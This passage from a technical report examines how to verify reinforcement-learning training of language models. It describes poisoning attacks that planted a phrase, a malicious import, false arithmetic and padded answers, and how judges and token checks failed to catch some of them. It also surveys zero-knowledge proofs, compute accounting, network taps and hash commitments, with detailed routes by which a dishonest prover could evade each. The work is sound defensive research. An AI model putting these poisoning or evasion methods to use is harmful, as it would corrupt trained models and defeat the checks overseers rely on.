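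The researchers tried to teach the honest participants' models four unwanted habits, and tested two defences. The first rejects a rollout if any token is not among the shared model's 50 most probable choices. The second uses another model, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, to check for errors and irrelevant or malicious content, and sets the reward to zero if it finds any.

| Unwanted habit | Result without a defence | With the token check | With the judge |
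|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting the phrase "All hail to the thief" | Almost 100% of answers within 40 updates | Prevented | Prevented |
| Importing the attacker's software library | Over 50% of programs | Prevented | Prevented |
| Calculating that 2 and 2 make 5 | About 90% | Not prevented | Learned at first, then unlearned after about 50 updates |
| Writing needlessly long answers | Length more than doubled | Not prevented | Not prevented |

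The token check missed the false sum because "5" was already among the model's 50 most likely continuations. It missed the long answers because they were genuine samples the attacker had selected for length. Blagoev and colleagues suggest a length limit for each kind of task, as well as known seeds and exactly repeatable calculations.

The 14-billion-weight judge accepted only 1.5% of the rollouts with false sums and 3.75% of those with the inserted phrase. When it had to decide without first writing out its criticism, it accepted 86% of the rollouts with the inserted phrase. It also rejected about a quarter of the dataset's correct solutions. A judge with 32 billion weights accepted 96% of these solutions and was slightly better at spotting false sums, but it accepted 37% of the rollouts with the inserted phrase. The researchers suspect that larger models focus on the task and overlook irrelevant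 additions.

One of the altered solutions shows why the rewards did not help. It gives the price of two $2 cartons of milk as $5, but then adds $4 for the milk to the total and reaches the correct answer. The reward program checks only that answer, and GRPO then applies the same advantage to every token in the rollout, including the incorrect $5.

The attacks also worked on models with 3 billion weights, although most took longer. Hiding the correct answers from the participants did not prevent the attacks. A penalty for drifting from the original model gave little protection and slowed honest learning.

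The same weakness affects any reward that examines only part of a rollout. A program can pass all its unit tests and still import a suspicious library, and an agent can run a warehouse at a profit while its reasoning contains political slogans. Recomputing a reward confirms that the rollout earned it, but the verifier still has to check the rest of the text by other means.

### Why a prover differs from a dishonest worker

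These attackers were workers who deceived the people training the model. A prover that owns the policy doesn't need to deceive a trainer, because it can write the prompts, reward the phrase openly in its code and supply every rollout. In the experiments, a small malicious share was still effective when each participant answered its own questions, because the attacker then wrote whole groups of rollouts, and a dishonest prover controls all the groups.

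*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) excludes these attacks because it assumes that a trusted party runs the training in one place. Under that assumption, it treats GRPO with rule-based rewards as essentially safe from poisoned preference labels, because this training uses no preference labels. Proof-of-learning also usually concerns training in one place, but the verifier does not trust the prover who runs it.

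The token check would also be weaker against a prover, because the prover supplies the checkpoints, which its earlier rollouts have already shaped. The verifier is most likely to notice an unwanted phrase in the early steps, when the phrase is still improbable.

In other respects the verifier is better placed than a trainer. It receives the prompts, the reward code and all the declared rollouts, and it can spend weeks examining them. If training started from a public model, the verifier also has one reference model that the prover did not supply. It can look for phrases that are common in late rollouts but very unlikely under the public model, and check which prompts and rewards reinforced them. Honest training produces such phrases too, so the verifier still has to judge whether each one belongs to the declared task.

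## Can cryptographic proofs or hardware measurements close the remaining gaps?

A cryptographic proof could show that the logged policy produced a rollout without revealing the policy's weights, but only if the proof covers the sampling as well as the update. No published system does this for a whole reinforcement-learning run. Measurements of chip time, power and network traffic can expose falsely claimed or undeclared work, but they cannot distinguish an honest run from a false one that takes the same amount of computation. Hashes published during the run limit what the prover can rewrite afterwards.

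### What a proof of training establishes

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the private values behind it. In training, those values are usually the data and the weights. *ZKBoost* (2026), a system for models made of decision trees, defines the statement precisely. The prover knows a dataset $D$ and a model $M$ that match its published commitments and satisfy

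$$M = \text{Train}(D)$$

where Train is the agreed training program. A prover that has no such dataset and model has practically no chance of producing a valid proof.

To build a proof, the prover turns the program into a huge set of equations between whole numbers modulo a prime. It then shows that it has values for every intermediate result that satisfy them all. The verifier's work stays small because there are shortcuts for checking a calculation without repeating it. Freivalds' algorithm for matrix multiplication is a simple example. To check a claim that $AB = C$, the verifier picks a random vector $r$ and compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. Suppose that

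$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}, \quad r = \begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}$$

Both sides equal (63, 143). If the prover had claimed 23 instead of 22, $Cr$ would be (65, 143) and the check would fail.

The equations either hold exactly or fail, so the verifier needs no threshold. But graphics processors round their results, so $A(Br)$ and $Cr$ can differ even when the multiplication was correct. Most systems therefore convert the model to whole numbers, as VRMaaS does with reward models. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) report in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* that their conversion raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 2% to 3%.

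In reinforcement learning, a proof that covers only the update gives no more evidence of the rollouts' origin than a rerun does. To establish where they came from, the proof must also cover these calculations for every rollout $o_i$ and reward $r_i$:

$$o_i = \text{Sample}(W_t, q_i, \text{seed}_i), \qquad r_i = R(q_i, o_i)$$

Whatever the prover leaves out of the proved program becomes an input that it can choose.

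| Left out of the proof | What the prover can still do |
|---|---|
| Sampling | Declare text from any source |
| Seeds that the verifier supplied | Try seeds until the policy writes what the prover wants |
| The number of samples and the filter | Discard genuine samples it dislikes |
| The tools and the environment | Steer the policy with invented replies |
| The reward program | Reinforce any answer it likes |

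Replies from live websites cannot be proved in this way, because the prover's machines do not compute them.

A verifier that is allowed to see the weights can replay the sampling with its own seeds and get nearly the same assurance as from a cryptographic proof. The proof's advantages are that it keeps the weights secret and requires very little computing power from the verifier.

### What existing systems can prove

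*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) compares systems by what their proofs certify. zkLLM proves one pass of a model over a text, while DeepProve and the commercial system Attestable prove that a model generated an output. VeriLoRA proves fine-tuning steps that use LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Akgül and colleagues combine many such steps into one proof. Kaizen proves complete training steps, but for an image classifier.

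*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the training out of the proof. The auditor chooses a scoring rule, the trainer commits to the finished weights, and only then does the auditor choose the test texts. The trainer then proves the model's score on those texts.

| System | What a proof covers | Model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One pass over a text | 13 billion weights | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens |
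| DeepProve | A whole generated text | 124 million weights | 1 minute for up to 174 tokens |
| Attestable | A generated output | 31 billion weights | 1 second for 53 tokens |
| Kaizen | One full training step | VGG-11 image classifier | About 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | One LoRA step | 3–13 billion weights | 122–249 seconds |
| Akgül and colleagues | A series of LoRA steps on a committed dataset | Size not reported | 16.8–31.2 seconds per step |
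| Liang and colleagues | A finished model's score on the auditor's texts | 1.1–13 billion weights | 41–131 seconds for 512 tokens, main operations only |

The times come from different hardware and settings, so they are only roughly comparable. They still suggest that sampling is becoming much easier to prove than training. If R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts had averaged 1,000 tokens, proving them at the speed DeepProve reached on a tiny model would take 58 years on one machine. At Attestable's speed, it would take about three years on one processor or just over a day on 1,000 of them. The proof would also have to cover the random choice of each token, using seeds from the verifier. For training, Xia and colleagues put the time to prove a LoRA step at about 1,000 times that of the step itself.

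A verifier could use the kind of proof Liang and colleagues describe to test logged rollouts against a committed checkpoint without seeing the weights, though the proof would not show how the model was produced. The proof's standard score is the negative log-probability of a text, which is what a likelihood test needs. At 131 seconds per text for a model with 13 billion weights, testing 10,000 rollouts of 512 tokens each would take about 15 days on one processor.

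### Proving random pieces of a large run

Proving every step of a large training run has seemed hopeless. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that it would multiply the computation by about 500,000. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose to prove only randomly chosen pieces, and to prove the rounded arithmetic that the processors really performed. Their design is for ordinary pretraining and works as follows:

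1. Before training, the prover publishes a hash that fixes the training program, the dataset and the initial weights.
2. The verifier names random examples from the dataset, and the prover proves one full training step on them. This ties the published program to a real computation.
3. At every step, the prover hashes six arrays of numbers in each layer. Each hash is the root of a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes that lets the prover later reveal a single number and show that it belongs to the array.
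4. Devices on the cables between servers independently hash the traffic.
5. The verifier picks steps, arrays and entries at random. The prover reruns the calculation and proves that each chosen entry follows from the committed inputs and matches the published hashes.

If 1% of an array's entries are false, 4,605 random checks will miss them all with probability

$$0.99^{4605} = e^{4605 \ln 0.99} \approx e^{-46.3} \approx 8 \times 10^{-21}$$

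The chance of detection is therefore slightly above $1 - 10^{-20}$. If only 0.1% of the entries deviated, a verifier using the same sample would miss the deviation about 1% of the time.

These figures are for one array in one step, and the verifier also has to pick a false step to check. If 1% of steps are false and the verifier checks 1,000 steps, it misses all the false ones with probability $0.99^{1000} \approx 4.3 \times 10^{-5}$. If only one step in 100,000 is false, the verifier misses it 99% of the time.

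Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the scheme would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights. Most of this comes from making the training repeat exactly, which slowed a real run of a 7-billion-weight model by 1.6% to 8.2%. Most of the rest is the estimated cost of hashing. For a run that costs $100 million, the total includes about $326,000 for proofs, enough for 10,600 small checks and ten complete steps. Proving 1,000 complete steps would cost about $14 million, more than the whole estimated overhead.

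Faulty hardware also complicates exact checks. In a run of this size, processors would silently corrupt roughly 100 to 1,000 results. An honest prover could then fail a check, and a dishonest one could blame a deviation on a fault. Unless the verifier can distinguish faults from cheating, it will again need to tolerate some error.

The design is still a plan, and nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of the gradient calculation for a full language model in the processors' own arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this the riskiest step and expect a working prototype within about three years.

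### What the plan lacks for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is one of 13 open problems in the plan's appendix, which lists what the proved program would need in addition:

- the seeds and settings for sampling;
- a check that the committed policy and seed generate each stored rollout;
- a commitment to the reference model, if the loss has a KL term;
- the reward rule, or a separate proof of training for a reward model;
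- a check of clipping, the limit that some methods put on the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend starting with mathematics and code, where fixed rules determine the rewards.

These additions would expose text from another source, but the prover could still select samples, because it would choose its own seeds and the list does not require it to account for the samples it discards. The proved program would therefore also need the verifier's seeds, the number of samples and the filter. The list also omits replies from tools.

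Checking random entries also works better for matrices than for text. If someone edits five of a rollout's 1,000 tokens and the proof covers 100 random positions, it misses all five edits about 59% of the time. The prover would need to prove every token of each rollout that the verifier picks.

The plan would let a prover promise in advance that a run contains no reinforcement learning, and each proof would then confirm that the program has no such phase. But the proof would not detect it if the prover sampled answers from an earlier model, kept those that earned a reward, and committed to them as an ordinary dataset.

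### Measuring how much computation took place

Compute accounting compares the computation a data centre performed with the amount its declared work should have taken. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al.) describes how a verifier could estimate the computation performed from the number of active chips or their power use.

Sampling a token takes about $2N$ operations for a model with $N$ weights, one multiplication and one addition per weight. A billion tokens from a 32-billion-weight policy therefore take

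$$2 \times (3.2 \times 10^{10}) \times 10^9 = 6.4 \times 10^{19}$$

operations. A model with one billion weights could write as much text with $2 \times 10^{18}$. Training the policy on the text takes about three times as many operations as sampling it from the policy, whoever wrote it.

| Source of a billion tokens | Sampling | Training the policy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 32-billion-weight policy | $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ | $1.92 \times 10^{20}$ | $2.56 \times 10^{20}$ |
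| A 1-billion-weight model | $0.2 \times 10^{19}$ | $1.92 \times 10^{20}$ | $1.94 \times 10^{20}$ |
| Existing documents | 0 | $1.92 \times 10^{20}$ | $1.92 \times 10^{20}$ |

A prover that claims to have sampled from the policy but used the small model would do 24% less computation than it claimed. In a run like INTELLECT-2, which spent 4.5 times as much computation on sampling as on training, the shortfall would be 79%. The verifier will notice the shortfall if its measurement error is smaller.

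This accuracy is hard to achieve because chips rarely work at full speed. Baker and colleagues give a range from below 1% to about 90% of the theoretical maximum. On a chip that can perform $10^{15}$ operations per second, sampling the billion tokens from the policy takes 44 chip-hours at 40% of the maximum speed and 356 at 5%. If the verifier assumes 5% and the prover achieves 40%, the prover has 311 chip-hours left for undeclared work. If the verifier assumes 40%, an honest prover that achieves only 5% cannot explain most of its chip time.

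Compute accounting can also expose selected rollouts, because selection takes extra sampling. A prover that draws 20 samples for each one it keeps needs $1.28 \times 10^{21}$ operations to collect a billion tokens, but declares only a twentieth of those operations. It would have to invent other work to explain the difference. Baker and colleagues warn that provers could report the same job several times or pad their code with calculations they never run. Made-up groups of equally rewarded answers would also explain the difference, unless the verifier replays some of them with its own seeds.

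A prover willing to do all the computation can still misreport what it trained on. If it samples a billion tokens from the policy, discards them and trains on other text, it performs $2.56 \times 10^{20}$ operations, the same number as an honest run. The chip-hours and total energy would also match the record.

The pattern of power use over time reveals more than the total. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a passive meter outside the chips can detect synchronous training hidden in a workload declared as inference, meaning one that only answers users' requests. The meter is less useful within a declared reinforcement-learning run, where the verifier expects both sampling and training.

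### Watching the network

A network tap copies the data that passes between chips or servers. Baker and colleagues consider it very difficult to tap the connections between chips, because these carry about a terabyte per second and are built into proprietary hardware. Links between servers carry about 100 gigabytes per second and are easier to tap, but they reveal less. Even this traffic would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the tap has to hash it or keep random samples.

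In the plan by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the taps guard against a prover that publishes consistent hashes for a computation that never took place, because the traffic hashes come from a device the prover does not control. But the taps miss everything that passes between chips inside a server.

For rollouts, a network tap at the edge of the data centre could be more useful. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that hashes and timestamps all traffic in and out. The verifier can later ask the prover to show that its declared workloads explain the traffic. An honest run on mathematics problems generates its rollouts inside the data centre, so little text has to enter it. If R1-Zero's 332,800 questions averaged 100 tokens, they would total about 33 million tokens, compared with 5.3 billion for rollouts of 1,000 tokens each. A prover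 that imported its rollouts would have about 160 times as much incoming text to explain.

The prover could get around this by storing the text in the data centre before monitoring began, or by running another model there to write it. Baker and colleagues also note that data can be hidden in harmless-looking inputs. The starting checkpoint of a large model, for instance, takes up many gigabytes, enough to hide plenty of text. If the policy is an agent that browses the web, a lot of text will enter for legitimate reasons.

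Developers are now testing such devices. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's pilot, which combines network taps with the seeded check of Karvonen and colleagues on a rack of Nvidia H200 processors. It also describes a testbed at the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded red team controls the test plan and publishes any failures. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a plan to examine the captured evidence on computers with no network connection, and to use zero-knowledge proofs if they mature.

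### Commitments published during the run

All these checks need a record that the prover cannot change once it knows what the verifier will examine. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use a chain of hashes, in which the entry for step $t$ is

$$a_t = H(a_{t-1} \,\|\, c_t \,\|\, h_t \,\|\, t)$$

Here $H$ is a hash function, $c_t$ is the commitment to the step's values, $h_t$ is the fingerprint of the network traffic, and $\|$ denotes concatenation. If the prover later changes anything in step 500, $c_{500}$ changes, and so does every entry from that step on. For reinforcement learning, $c_t$ would have to cover the prompts, rollouts, rewards and discarded samples.

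Before training, the verifier also commits to the random value that will determine its checks by publishing a hash of it, and it reveals the value only after the chain is complete. This prevents the prover from predicting the checks and the verifier from changing them to suit itself. If the prover has lost the data for a chosen check, the verifier has to reject the record, since otherwise the prover could discard data that would fail the check and claim to have lost it.

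This rule requires a lot of storage. One copy of a 405-billion-weight model takes 810 gigabytes, so keeping a copy for each of 10,400 steps would take 8.4 petabytes. The prover could instead keep occasional checkpoints and recompute the rest, if its training repeats exactly. Another option is to check the run in short windows and delete the data after each one. In reinforcement learning, a window could match one round of sampling. With 16 updates per round, as in R1-Zero's training, the copies of the 405-billion-weight model would take 13 terabytes.

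Liu and Sharma reduce the work of committing to the weights at every step. Their system multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, much narrower matrix and hashes the product. They prove that changing only a few weights would alter the product. To keep the hash unchanged, a forger therefore has to change many weights, which is easier to detect when the system replays the step.

Commitments are more effective when they have deadlines and the verifier knows how much computing power the prover has. Even with the verifier's seeds, rounding leaves roughly a million acceptable versions of a 1,000-token rollout. Generating them all from a 32-billion-weight policy would take about $6.7 \times 10^{18}$ operations if beginnings shared by several versions are computed only once. A prover with 1,000 chips, each performing $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, would need 17 seconds per rollout, or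 38 hours for a round of 8,192. If it had to publish its hashes within ten minutes of receiving the seeds, it could search every version of only about 36 rollouts. The deadline limits searches for rare features more than searches for common ones, because a prover can find a common feature without trying every version.

The prover has to publish these commitments from the start of the run. If it could create the chain of hashes after training, it would have the whole run to prepare a false record.
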